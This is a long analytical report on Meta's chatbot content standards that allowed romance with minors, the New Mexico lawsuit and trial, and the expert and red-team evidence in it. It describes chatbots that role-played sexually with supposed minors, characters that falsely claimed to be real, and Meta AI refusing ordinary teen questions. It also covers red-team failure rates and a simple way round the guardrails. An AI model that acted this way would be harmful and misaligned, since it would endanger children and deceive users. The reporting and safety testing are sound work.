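*Meta's AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors* quotes a statement in which Meta distinguished its policies from "hundreds of examples, notes, and annotations" by teams working through hypothetical cases. The distinction may be reasonable, since an executive can approve 200 pages without reading every note, and somebody may have added notes after the approval. But Stone didn't say who had added them or when, and Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

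The explanation is doubtful because the section permitted romance as a general rule and gave examples to illustrate it. Whoever wrote the section had also considered where romance ends and sex begins, which is unusual for an accidental mistake.

Meta's changes in the spring of 2025 are stronger evidence. After the Journal presented its findings, Meta made a separate version of Meta AI for teen accounts that refused to go beyond kissing. This version still allowed some romance, even though Meta knew journalists were watching. Four months later, Meta called its written permission for romance with children an error. Given these changes and the March 2024 message about romance chatbots for under-18s, Meta most likely gave that permission deliberately and called it an error because it later regretted the decision.

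### The same line in February 2024

The standards resemble the position attributed to Zuckerberg in February 2024. Both restricted explicit talk, and neither, as reported, ruled out milder romance.

Zuckerberg's reported views differed from Meta's standards and product. His reported limit covered "at least" younger teens, while the standards permitted romance with children generally, and their one reported age line was at 13. He also reportedly opposed letting adults have romances with under-age characters, yet in April 2025 the Journal found that adult accounts could still do so with characters that said they were in the high-school age range. That should have been impossible if the rules and the product had directly followed his views.

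The public record shows only a similarity between the 2024 messages and the standards. None of the reported messages mentions the standards, and no reported passage of the standards mentions Zuckerberg. Meta hasn't said when the romance passage was written, so it could be older than the February meeting. Separating romance from explicit sex is also a fairly obvious compromise for a company that wants lively chatbots and no pornography, so two groups could have reached it independently. Belanger suggested that pressure from Zuckerberg had led employees to these rules, but this was an inference, and Meta would not comment on Zuckerberg's role.

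The Journal's account of the rebuke after Defcon comes closest to linking Zuckerberg to the standards, because his displeasure led to a specific exception for romantic role-play. Current and former employees also told Reuters that the standards reflected the company's emphasis on engagement. But Horwitz reported both stories, possibly from some of the same people, and did not report in either that Zuckerberg read or approved the document. The people who wrote it very likely knew what he wanted, since product managers freely passed on his complaints. A revision history showing that someone added the passage after a meeting with him would be much better evidence.

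### Tests after the first repairs

Common Sense Media (2025) published its own tests of Meta AI on 28 August 2025, after Meta's fixes that spring. It ran the tests with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation, using accounts modelled on teenagers, some aged 14, on Instagram, WhatsApp, Facebook and the Meta AI app.

The filters for sexual content had improved a lot, though they still let some explicit role-play through. They also missed situations described without explicit words. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old described a teacher's sexual abuse, Meta AI asked chatty follow-up questions and didn't suggest telling an adult. It also turned away ordinary questions about friendship and growing up. Common Sense Media recommended replacing keyword filters with ones that consider context. That would address both problems, since a list of forbidden words can block a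 sensible question and let a disturbing story through.

Some characters told testers that they were real, and one claimed to have seen a tester in the school hallway. Reuters had found no rule in the standards against a chatbot claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet. Companions also sent sexualised pictures of themselves to teen accounts, and some role-play about drugs turned sexual.

*Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), given to a US Senate subcommittee, reported that only about one in five conversations that clearly involved self-harm or suicide triggered a suitable crisis response. Meta said it had fixed the problems, but on 12 September testers could still get harmful replies, including some that encouraged a supposed 14-year-old who was misusing laxatives. Meta's own red-team results from June 2025 became public only at the 2026 trial.

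Common Sense Media was campaigning to keep under-18s off Meta's companions, and its assessment doesn't give the total number of conversations, so its "one in five" figure is best read as "usually failed". Torney said The Washington Post had reviewed the tests and that many of the results had been independently corroborated. This is strong evidence that the replies were real, but not that they were typical.

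Testing can also miss harm. Torney said guardrails weaken as a conversation gets longer, because the safety instructions drop out of the text the model can take into account. If so, a tester who stops after ten minutes may see safer behavior than a teenager who talks to the same character all evening.

### How many teenagers use companions

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) announced a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. The figure most people quote from it is the 72% who had ever used an AI companion. According to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, 52% used them a few times a month or more, and 13% used them daily.

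The 72% is probably too high. *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (Axios, 2025) noted that the survey's definition of companions, "digital friends or characters", could also include general tools such as ChatGPT. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the study, told Education Week (2025) that some teens might have confused companions with ordinary chatbots. Some probably did, since only 64% of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed by Pew, an American polling organisation, in autumn 2025 said they used AI chatbots of any kind, Courthouse News reported.

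Pew Research Center (2026) also found that 16% of teenagers used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. These figures are a better guide than the 72% to how many teenagers used chatbots for companionship, because they describe what teenagers did and don't depend on what they thought a "companion" was. *AI Chatbots & Teen Social Emotional Skills* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that 20% of teenagers used Meta AI, compared with 59% for ChatGPT.

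Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found more personal use than Pew had. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, which works out to about 32% of all the children surveyed. The question was broader than Pew's and covered anyone who had ever done this, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that use nearly tripled in six months. Only 2% named a social media company's AI, such as Meta's, as the one they used most.

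None of these figures measures romantic conversation or separates Meta's characters from its assistant. A fifth of American teenagers is millions of people, but it is unknown how many of them flirted with a Meta character.

In the 2026 survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK for their age, and 8% said this had happened more than once. The children decided what counted, and most were probably describing ChatGPT or another product not made by Meta. But nobody had asked them to try to break a chatbot, so "manufactured" is a poor objection to their reports.

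Only a third of those children told a trusted adult. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer and child-safety whistleblower, told Belanger that most teens won't use a feature labelled "Report". In August 2025 Meta AI's own interface had no such feature, only a way to mark a reply as bad. A low number of complaints would therefore be very weak evidence that Meta's chatbots rarely went wrong with children.

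## October 2025 to January 2026: how the documents reached the public

Chatbots entered the New Mexico case late. When the state amended its complaint on 9 January 2024, while the case was briefly in federal court, the suit still focused on feeds, recommendations and predators. A federal judge sent it back to Santa Fe in February, according to Tech Policy Press, and discovery went ahead after Judge Biedscheid refused to dismiss the case that May. In September 2024 the state won an order requiring Meta to preserve relevant documents. By the end of October, each side was complaining that the other had not handed over enough.

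The preservation order barred Meta from deleting records but did not require the company to hand them over. It also left open whether chatbot records were "relevant" to a complaint that never mentioned chatbots.

Torrez began talking about chatbots in August 2025, the month Reuters revealed Meta's content standards. In Axios' *New Mexico emerges as a hub for kids online safety* (2025), he said his lawsuit described how Meta's "lax policies, algorithms, and AI chatbots" had made the company the largest online marketplace for predators. That overstated what he had filed. Meta's spokesperson, Dani Lever, responded by citing the company's work against predators, such as its technology and its reports to law enforcement, and didn't mention chatbots.

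Axios noted that discovery had already closed in the large California cases about social media and children. In New Mexico it ran until December, so Torrez could still ask for the records behind the summer's news stories.

### The fight over the records

Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* described two motions that the attorney general's office had filed by October 2025. In one, the office complained that Meta had refused to fully produce its internal records about chatbots that reportedly had sexualised conversations with children and teenagers. The other concerned Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who claimed that the company's lawyers had interfered with its internal research on youth safety. The state wanted to subpoena him to testify, and Meta would not consent.

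Sattizahn's claim was relevant to a case about misleading the public. If lawyers shaped what Meta's researchers could study or write down, a lack of internal evidence of harm would be weak evidence that the products were safe. The claim could also support an argument that Meta had left out information parents needed.

In emails that the state attached to its motions, Meta's lawyers wrote that the records and Sattizahn's testimony were irrelevant and went beyond an earlier court order. In a 10 October filing, Meta also argued that producing the chatbot records was "entirely infeasible" with two months of fact discovery left and four months until trial, Axios reported.

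The argument about time was the better one. Lawyers have to find such records, check them for confidential legal advice and give the other side's experts a chance to read them, and two months is not long for that. The state could also have acted sooner, since The Wall Street Journal had published its tests in April. But a party that holds on to records has less reason to complain that the deadline is close, so the strength of the argument depends largely on when the state first asked for them. Neither news report gives that date.

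The relevance argument was weaker, at least at this stage. Discovery covers more than a jury will hear, because lawyers can't argue about whether a document belongs in a trial until they have seen it. Meta had also put the chatbots inside Instagram and Messenger and opened them to 13-year-olds, which made it hard to call the chatbots irrelevant to a lawsuit about Instagram's dangers to children.

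Biedscheid sided with the state on the chatbot records at a hearing on 7 November. Axios reported that it was not yet clear which records Meta would have to produce, and its account of the ruling doesn't mention Sattizahn.

Eighty days later, messages from Meta's safety staff were public. The November ruling may well be the reason. But the state had complained that Meta refused to produce the records *fully*, so Meta had perhaps already handed over some of them, and those could have included the messages by Sinha, Davis and Clegg. Either way, Meta produced at least some chatbot records before the trial, so "entirely infeasible" was an exaggeration if it referred to all of them.

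### What Meta wanted kept from the jury

After losing on discovery, Meta tried to avoid a trial by filing motions for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the facts in dispute could not change the result. Biedscheid denied all of the motions on 12 January 2026, according to NM Political Report's *New Mexico AG's lawsuit against Meta heads to trial* (2026).

According to KANW's *New Mexico v. Meta civil trial over child exploitation*, Torrez said the ruling would let jurors see the evidence his office had collected since it sued. That was a little optimistic, because a judge who sends a claim to trial has not yet approved each piece of evidence, and Meta had also filed motions in limine to keep whole subjects from the jurors.

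Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), published on 21 January, listed chatbots among the subjects Meta sought to bar, along with self-harm, harms across the state, earlier cases against the company, its wealth, and the site Zuckerberg made in college for rating students' looks.

Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Wired that the requests about earlier cases, wealth and the college site seemed "pretty standard and straightforward". He thought others, such as those about self-harm, statewide harms and chatbots, were "quite aggressive", but added that an outsider could not easily tell whether Meta had a specific reason for them. Lemley is not neutral, since he defended Meta in a copyright lawsuit and then dropped the company in disgust at its direction. But he found half of Meta's requests standard, which makes his criticism of the other half more believable.

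The standard requests are meant to keep irrelevant facts from influencing the jury. Jurors who learn how rich a company is may decide that it can afford to lose, and a website Zuckerberg made as a student does not show whether Meta misled parents in New Mexico.

Meta's request to keep the issue of harm to the state as a whole from the jury, one of the requests Lemley found aggressive, was less bold than it looked. That harm is relevant mostly to the nuisance claim, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court had reserved for the judge.

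The request about chatbots is harder to defend on that ground. The jury had to decide whether Meta told people the truth about the risks of its apps, and by 2024 those apps contained chatbots. Meta's best argument was that the subject would inflame the jurors. A juror who hears that a company wrote rules permitting romantic talk with children may stop caring about the details of a consumer protection law.

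Laura Marquez-Garrett, a lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, which sues social media companies, more or less confirmed that danger when she spoke to Axios about the California trials. Chatbots were not part of the case there, but she expected jurors to "inherently understand" that the companies were hurting children through AI tools. That would help plaintiffs, but motions in limine exist to prevent this kind of reasoning from outside the evidence.

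### How Biedscheid ruled

Meta did not get the order it sought barring any mention of chatbots, which would have kept the state's computer science expert, Damon McCoy, from testifying about them. On 16 February 2026, a week after jurors began hearing evidence, McCoy testified that Meta had released its chatbots and its short-video feature, Reels, without proper testing. He based this on internal company documents, according to Hughes (2026), in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*.

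The terms of the ruling aren't clear from his testimony. Biedscheid may have denied the request outright, or he may have allowed some chatbot evidence and excluded the rest, including some of the 2024 messages. A judge worried about inflaming the jury could reasonably admit evidence about how Meta tested the product but exclude the most lurid conversations.

The New Mexico judge's handling of other evidence suggests a fairly permissive ruling with limits. *Section 230 plays differently in parallel Calif., New Mexico social media trials* (Swift and Hughes, 2026) compares him with Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who was hearing a case against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles at the same time. Kuhl tried to exclude all evidence about content and admit only evidence about design features. She warned Meta's lawyers not to ask the head of Instagram about the platform's efforts against bullying, because the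 plaintiff could then respond with evidence of content that Meta had failed to remove.

Biedscheid was much more lenient. Meta tried to exclude videos that its former engineer Arturo Bejar had made while testing Instagram's safety features for teenagers, but Biedscheid let jurors in Santa Fe see them. When the state's lawyers prepared a screen recording of Instagram that happened to include a clip about grooming, however, he called showing it "obviously dumb" and contrary to his earlier instructions on content. The lawyers edited out the clip.

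The difference between the two judges mattered particularly for chatbots. AI companions do harm largely through what they write, so it is difficult to explain to a jury what is wrong with their design without describing that content. Under Kuhl's approach, the state would probably have struggled to make that case.

### The filing of 26 January

The messages became public on Monday 26 January, a week before the trial was due to start. Reuters called the document that contained them a "filing" and did not say what the state was asking the judge to do.

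The state probably made the filing to oppose Meta's request to keep evidence about chatbots from the jury. Biedscheid had already decided the motions for summary judgment, and the main question left was which evidence the jurors would hear. A lawyer arguing that chatbots belonged in the trial would attach this sort of message. But this is a guess from the timing, and the state may have written the filing for an earlier dispute. Courts often receive documents under seal and release them later, and Reuters gave the same date for the filing and its release.

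The document was a piece of advocacy with evidence attached, not a new complaint, and no judge had ruled on its account of events. The lawyers chose which messages to attach and wrote the sentence accusing Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", of rejecting its safety staff's recommendations.

Parts of the record remained redacted, including the name of the employee who relayed Zuckerberg's views in February 2024. This makes the message harder to assess, because someone who reported to Zuckerberg would be a much better source than someone who had heard his views from a colleague. The names of Sinha, Davis and Clegg were not redacted, so the public could identify the people who objected more easily than those who passed on the decisions.

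In another filing, which the Albuquerque Journal quoted, the state's lawyers also argued that the trial should take place "in a public forum", with access for the media. They had principled reasons for this under New Mexico's transparency law, but publicity also suited them because the documents embarrassed Meta whether or not jurors saw them.

### From missing guardrails to misled consumers

The filing, as Reuters quoted it, accused Meta of declining to build reasonable guardrails, which is a complaint about a product. Under the Unfair Practices Act, the jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people. A company can sell a product with poor guardrails without misleading anyone if it is honest about the gaps.

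After the ruling of 12 January, Torrez said both that Meta had "misled the public" and that it had endangered children through "a series of platform design decisions made by Meta's executives". On this theory, the internal messages matter because they record what Meta knew. If its safety staff had warned that a product could sexualise minors, and the company kept describing its apps as safe for teenagers, then Meta deceived the public as well as designing the product badly.

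To apply the theory to chatbots, the state needed to pair each private warning with a public statement, or identify a risk that Meta had a duty to disclose and didn't. The reported parts of the filing contain no such pairing, though candidates would not have been hard to find. Meta's 2023 letter to Senator Markey listed safeguards for its chatbots at length, and a few months later its employees wrote that leaders had refused to let parents turn the chatbots off. As late as January 2026, a Meta spokesperson told KANW that the company was proud of "providing parents with tools to manage their teens' experiences".

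The link is plausible but not automatic, because the claim requires that parents in New Mexico were misled, and few of them read letters to senators. The claim that the risk was left out is probably stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone having read a particular statement.

### What the headlines did with it

Andy Stone attacked the Reuters headline on X and quoted it without its last words, "court filing alleges". He argued that the story contradicted the headline because it cited a document in which Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with, in Stone's paraphrase, young people.

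Stone had a point about explicit talk, but he criticized the wrong sentence. The headline's last three words make it a fair report of what the state claimed. The article's opening is easier to fault, because it says that Zuckerberg "approved allowing minors to access" the companions and attributes this to Meta's internal documents rather than to the state. None of the messages that Reuters quoted records such an approval.

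IBTimes UK's headline stated without attribution that Zuckerberg had overruled his experts. Its article also described his personal intervention as "central to the lawsuit", which is wrong because the state filed the suit before the messages existed and he was no longer a defendant. The article listed more rejected proposals than the quoted messages support, including limits on romantic interactions with minors. Engadget's headline was closest to the evidence. It made the smaller claim that he was "initially opposed to parental controls" and attributed it to the legal filing.

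In Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026), John Gruber wrote that a friend who had worked for years in a large company had warned him that a manager who claims to speak for the chief executive may be lying to get his way. Gruber accepted this but suggested setting Zuckerberg's role aside, since Meta had still shipped the chatbots for teenagers to use. Meta was the only defendant in the case, so Gruber's focus on the company summarizes the filing better than most of the news coverage did.

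### The political reaction

Demand Progress, an advocacy group campaigning to stop Congress from blocking state AI laws, took up the story within a week. Its *Zuckerberg Funds Pro-AI PACs After Letting Chatbots Flirt with Minors* (2026) cited the messages alongside a Politico report that Meta had given $65 million to two political committees working to weaken state AI safeguards. The group's policy director, Emily Peterson-Cassin, called it "the height of self-serving, corporate recklessness" to allow romantic conversations with minors and then pay to fight the laws that could protect them.

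The group treated Zuckerberg's personal responsibility as settled, which the messages don't justify. Its argument about Meta is stronger. The company was asking to be trusted with fewer state rules just as its own records showed staff losing arguments about safety, which is relevant to any legislator deciding whether to leave protecting minors to the company.

The filing seems to have drawn less attention in Congress. Senators Katie Britt, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, led a letter to Zuckerberg on 6 February that relied on a different court filing, unsealed in the California litigation late in 2025. They asked why Meta had delayed making young users' accounts private by default and how it handled reports of sex trafficking and child sexual abuse material (Office of Senator Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz Lead Letter Demanding Answers From Meta*, 2026).

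Senators had already reacted angrily to chatbots the previous August, when the content standards leaked, and those standards were more shocking than anything in the January filing. Meta had also paused teenagers' access to its characters only days before the messages came out, so it had already met the most obvious demand a senator could have made.

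## February and March 2026: the jury trial

Jurors in Santa Fe heard opening statements on 9 February 2026, two weeks after the messages about AI companions became public. For the next six weeks they heard mostly about older issues at Meta: algorithms that recommend accounts and posts, adults who contact children, and features that make it hard to stop using Instagram. Press coverage of the trial mentions chatbots in the testimony of one witness, Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University.

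Even McCoy spent much of his testimony on subjects other than the chatbots. Judge Biedscheid accepted him on 12 February as an expert in the systems that social media companies use against abuse. The next day McCoy discussed autoplay, endless scroll and notifications, which he said people inside Meta considered "dark patterns and addictive-like designs", according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court. He turned to the chatbots on Monday 16 February.

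### The red-team report of 6 June 2025

McCoy took the jury through an internal Meta report, dated 6 June 2025, on red teaming of a chatbot product. The chatbot failed 66.8% of the time in scenarios about child sexual exploitation. It failed 63.6% of the time in scenarios about sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and 54.8% in those about suicide and self-harm. McCoy said that, given how severe some of the conversations were, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to".

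McCoy's university, NYU Tandon, summarised the results in *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, which says the chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time". This is the share of red-teamers' attacks that succeeded, 66.8% before rounding. Red-teamers write their prompts to provoke failures, so the figure does not measure how often Meta's chatbots fail in ordinary conversations.

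How often children received such replies also depends on how often they sent prompts like the testers'. If one conversation in 10,000 contained such a prompt, a failure rate of 66.8% would mean that about one conversation in 15,000 produced such a reply. The red team's result is therefore compatible with Meta's claim in April 2025 that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's replies to users under 18. Meta's figure covered ordinary use, while the red team measured how well the guardrails held when someone tried to get past them.

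By that measure, the guardrails performed poorly. A user who fails can try again, and if each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 96% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a professional tester may know tricks that a 14-year-old doesn't. But The Wall Street Journal's reporters had got past Meta's guardrails by asking a chatbot to return to an earlier scene, so the tricks may have been simple.

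If every test counted once, at least 184 tests, with 123 failures, would be needed to get the rounded rate of 66.8% for child exploitation. The other two rates could come from far fewer tests. For example, seven failures in eleven tests would give 63.6%. That rate is also hard to interpret because it combines sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, and a chatbot could be good at refusing one of these and bad at refusing another.

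The 66.8% failure rate also depends on what Meta's testers counted as a failure. In June 2025, Meta's content standards still permitted romantic conversation with children, and the company removed that passage only in August. If the testers graded replies against those standards, they would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child within the permitted limits, and the failure rate under the rules Meta later announced would be higher than 66.8%.

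### Did Meta launch the product it tested?

Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied on X after Axios reported the testimony. "After our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product", he wrote, adding that this was why products are tested. McCoy had told the court that the document showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed".

The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) follows Stone's account, while the headline on the university's notice suggests that children could use the chatbots. Neither headline helps much to settle the matter, since Stone speaks for the defendant and the university employs the state's witness.

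The dispute is partly about AI Studio, which Meta had opened to the American public more than ten months before the date on the report. Stone therefore can't have meant that Meta never launched it. He may have meant a new model that would run inside it, or a new version for teenagers. In either case, McCoy could have seen the name of a product already in use and concluded that the results came from the public version. "Deployed" is also ambiguous, because engineers deploy software to test servers as well as to customers.

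Stone is probably right that Meta held back the product it tested. Companies usually red-team a product before they release it, and the state's lawyers, who had the document, could have exposed a false statement during the trial. But Stone didn't name the product, and McCoy was testifying under oath about a document he had studied. Meta could settle this by publishing the report, which doesn't appear to be public. McCoy's testimony should be on video, since Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) says the network recorded all proceedings in front of the jury.

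If Stone is right, the report counts somewhat against McCoy's broader claim, which Hughes reported, that Meta released its chatbots without proper testing, because in this case Meta found a serious problem and cancelled the launch. The state needed evidence about the testing Meta did before it released its first characters in September 2023 and AI Studio the following summer. McCoy relied on internal documents for his claim about those releases, but the June 2025 report can't show what testing Meta had done a year or two earlier.

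Stone's answer doesn't show that the chatbots Meta did release were safe, either. Common Sense Media tested those in the summer of 2025 and found that they usually failed to respond appropriately to conversations about self-harm. The Journal had found that they engaged in sexual role-play with supposed minors that spring. The red-team report adds precise numbers from Meta's own staff, but the evidence that children could reach unsafe chatbots doesn't depend on it.

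### What executives told the jury

Zuckerberg didn't appear in person. On 4 March jurors watched the deposition he had recorded in 2025, the one in which he complained of pressure to "censor our services". Previn Warren, one of the state's lawyers, told him that users had been telling the company for 15 years that its products were addictive. Zuckerberg said people used that word "colloquially", and that addiction was "not what we're trying to do with the products".

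Zuckerberg conceded that Meta had once set employees goals for increasing the time teenagers spent on its platform, Lee reported, but said the company had moved to other measures from about 2017. According to *Jurors wade through evidence in Meta trial about social media risks* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, he also said that safety was "extremely important for the service" because people want to use something they trust.

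The reported parts of the deposition deal with addiction, time spent, cosmetic filters and censorship, but not chatbots. This may be because the state's lawyers questioned Zuckerberg before they had the chatbot records that mention a "Mark decision". Meta was still resisting full production of its chatbot records in October 2025, and Biedscheid didn't rule on them until 7 November.

Testimony from other executives gave the state more chances to raise the subject. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, appeared on video the day before Zuckerberg. Lawyers asked him about safety, profits and policies that might lead to unwanted contact between adults and young users. He doubted that people could be clinically addicted to social media, Fortune (2026) reported. On 12 March an Instagram safety executive testified that he "dropped everything" after a journalist found the app linking minors to accounts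 with sexual themes. He had written in a company chat that it "looks pretty bad", according to *Meta youth safety head, psychologist testify in New Mexico case* (Dinzeo, 2026).

Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, testified before the jury on 16 March. Hughes (2026), in *Meta's Antigone Davis draws on personal experience in New Mexico trial testimony*, reported that she gave a personal view of how Meta was working to help its users. In January 2024, Davis had sent a message backing Ravi Sinha's objection to romantic companions that pose as minors. She would have been the most useful person to ask about that message and what happened after she sent it, but there is no report that anyone did.

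Two days later Bryce Bartlett, a Meta vice president for research, disputed that social media causes mental health problems in teenagers. *Meta VP disputes link between social media, teen mental health* (Swift, 2026) reported that under cross-examination he had to address internal documents in which many teens said they had little or no control over their Instagram use. The state used the same technique with several witnesses, contrasting executives' reassurances with the company's own records, and it would have suited the chatbot messages well.

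Even Brian Levine, the expert whom Biedscheid later cited on the sexual misuse of chatbots, seems not to have discussed chatbots in front of the jury. MLex, a legal news service, reported that his February testimony was about groomers and child sexual abuse material. "When we put children on playgrounds, we watch, right?" he asked. He testified about chatbots in May, before the judge alone.

### Did the jurors see the 2024 messages?

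The state probably didn't show jurors the messages by Sinha and Davis, the notes of the February 2024 meeting or the exchange about parental controls, or showed them only briefly. None of the main accounts of the trial says that it did. The Associated Press overview of the evidence in late March doesn't mention this material, and neither do reports of the closing arguments and the verdict.

The lack of news coverage is, by itself, weak evidence that the messages were not used at trial. The trial involved thousands of pages of documents and scores of witnesses, and reporters who had covered the messages in January had less reason to write about them again in March. McCoy did use some internal records about chatbots, and the messages could have been among them.

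The closing argument is better evidence. Linda Singer, a lawyer for the state, told jurors on 23 March that the safety problems "weren't mistakes" but came from "a corporate philosophy that chose growth and engagement over children's safety". A message saying that staff had pushed hard for an off switch and Zuckerberg had refused it would have strongly supported that claim. But *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026) reports other examples, which are sensational content that Meta's algorithms recommended to teenagers, loss of control over time online, and poor enforcement of the minimum age of 13.

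Biedscheid may have excluded the messages, although he let McCoy talk about chatbots. Or the state may have chosen not to use them. Singer was asking jurors to punish "a decade" of conduct, and chatbots had been on Meta's platforms for less than three years of that time. A dispute over what an unnamed employee meant by "U18" could also have used up trial time without adding many violations to the total.

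### "Disclosure, not deception"

Meta's main defence was that it had told people about the dangers. Its lawyer Kevin Huff said in his opening statement that Meta had repeatedly warned parents and teens that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone", he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). He made the same argument about under-age users, telling jurors that Meta wasn't hiding that large numbers of children used its apps. "That's disclosure, not deception", he said, according to the Albuquerque Journal.

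This is a serious defence to a claim about deception, and no platform with billions of posts can promise to catch every bad one. In his closing argument, Huff went further, saying the state had to prove that Meta "intentionally lied". He argued that the company's safety work, which sometimes reduced growth, showed the opposite.

The state replied that Meta had given only general warnings despite having specific knowledge of the harm. Singer cited internal research in which one in three teens experienced "problematic use", Meta's preferred term for what the state called addiction. Meta had not published that figure. Parents would learn much more from it than from a warning that some people find it hard to log off.

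Huff's defence works less well for chatbots than for posts. When a stranger's post gets past a filter, Meta can say that it tried to block the post and had warned that it would sometimes fail. A chatbot's flirtatious reply comes from Meta's own model, and until August 2025 Meta's written standards allowed such replies to children. Parents who were told that harmful content sometimes gets through would not know from this that Meta permitted it. This would have been a strong argument for the state, but there is no report that its lawyers presented it to the jury.

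### 37,500 teenagers, two penalties each

The jury began deliberating on the afternoon of Monday 23 March and returned its verdict the next day. It found that Meta had wilfully engaged in unfair or deceptive trade practices and in unconscionable ones. "Unconscionable" here meant that Meta had knowingly taken advantage of people's lack of knowledge, according to The Star's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million in New Mexico trial* (2026). PBS described those people as children, whose vulnerability and inexperience Meta had exploited.

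Jurors counted 37,500 violations under each of the two claims, according to *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026). At the maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty for all 75,000 came to $375 million.

Before the verdict, the two sides disagreed about what counted as a violation. Meta wanted one penalty for each misleading statement or unfair practice, however many people it reached. Under that rule, a hundred misleading statements would have cost the company at most $500,000. But Biedscheid instructed jurors to count the New Mexicans under 18 who had used a platform because they lacked proper information about its risks, so the potential penalty grew with that number.

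Singer started with the state's estimate of 208,700 monthly users under 18 in New Mexico. Two $5,000 penalties for each of them would total about $2.1 billion. She also offered a lower figure of $1.3 billion. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026), the state based that figure on an estimate that 21% of teenage users had experienced harm. That estimate does not by itself explain the figure, because 21% of 208,700 is about 43,800 teenagers, and two penalties for each would total only about $438 million.

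Huff said he had learned only that weekend that the state would ask for such a sum, and complained that it had called no expert to explain the calculation. His complaint was fair, because the instruction required the jury to decide what teenagers would have done if they had known more, and a count of users, or even of harmed users, doesn't show that. Many teenagers join Instagram because their friends are there, and would stay despite any warning.

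The jury's figure of 37,500 is 18% of the state's estimate of users, fairly close to the 21% the state said had been harmed, though that may be a coincidence. Linda Payton, a juror, told reporters that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected but had wanted the maximum penalty for each. Newsday reported that she thought each child was worth the maximum. The 37,500 is better read as a compromise than as an estimate of how many teenagers Meta misled.

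The $375 million was a small sum for Meta, which was worth about $1.5 trillion, 4,000 times as much. Meta's shares rose 5% in early after-hours trading, and the company said it would appeal.

### What the jury didn't decide

The jurors didn't have to say which risks Meta had concealed. The instruction refers only to "the alleged risks", which at trial included sexual exploitation, addiction and harm to mental health. One juror could have voted against Meta because of predators and another because of endless scroll. All of them could have dismissed McCoy's evidence about chatbots and still reached the same verdict.

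Chatbots probably contributed little to the count, because jurors were instructed to count users of the platform rather than users of one feature. To count a teenager because of the chatbots alone, jurors had to believe that the teenager would have given up Instagram or Facebook altogether on learning what the chatbots might say. Some parents might have insisted on that, but a teenager could also have kept the app and ignored the chatbots.

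In its August 2026 account of its victory, the New Mexico Department of Justice summarised its consumer protection claims under four headings: deceptive statements about safety, algorithms that steered minors toward harm, weak age checks and addictive design. The list doesn't mention chatbots, though the department introduced it as a selection of its allegations. Biedscheid, who heard all the evidence, later relied on the verdict as a sign that Meta had behaved unreasonably and had told the public too little, but he didn't treat it as a finding about chatbots.

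The jury also made no decision about Zuckerberg, who had stopped being a defendant in May 2024. Its findings concerned Meta, whose liability did not depend on whether he had personally refused to give parents an off switch or GenAI's managers had used his name to get their way.

Attorney General Torrez made the verdict sound closer to the January filing than it was. In a statement that Dinzeo and colleagues quoted, he said Meta's executives had ignored their own staff's warnings and "lied to the public about what they knew". The jury accepted that Meta had misled people, and much of the evidence came from employees' warnings. Because jurors accepted this kind of argument about other products, the state's theory about the chatbot messages is more credible. But they might not have accepted it about chatbots, where the state would still have needed to identify what Meta had told parents and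 explain why it was misleading.

A Meta spokesperson accused the state of "cherry picking select documents" for its arguments at trial, much as Stone had done in January. Meta had a six-week trial in which to show the jury whatever the state had left out, and it lost. Stone's complaint about the chatbot messages was not tested in this way, because neither side is known to have shown them to the jurors.

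## May to August 2026: the judge's order on chatbots

Judge Biedscheid heard the second phase of the trial without a jury from 4 to 22 May 2026, and on 6 August he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance. Four of the 201 numbered paragraphs in his judgment deal with chatbots. One is a finding of fact, and in the other three, near the end, he explains and imposes two prohibitions on what Meta's chatbots may do.

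### Eight pages of testimony

The New Mexico First Judicial District Court based its finding of fact on what Brian Levine, the child-exploitation expert, told the judge on 7 May about the sexual misuse of Meta's chatbots. The court cites about eight pages of this testimony, from a trial transcript of more than 21,000 pages.

Biedscheid stated the finding right after describing how Meta's algorithms recommend children's accounts to predators. The "harmful engagement", he wrote, "extends to users interacting with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way". He didn't give a figure for how often this happens, describe any New Mexico child harmed by a chatbot, or distinguish Meta's assistant from its chatbot characters.

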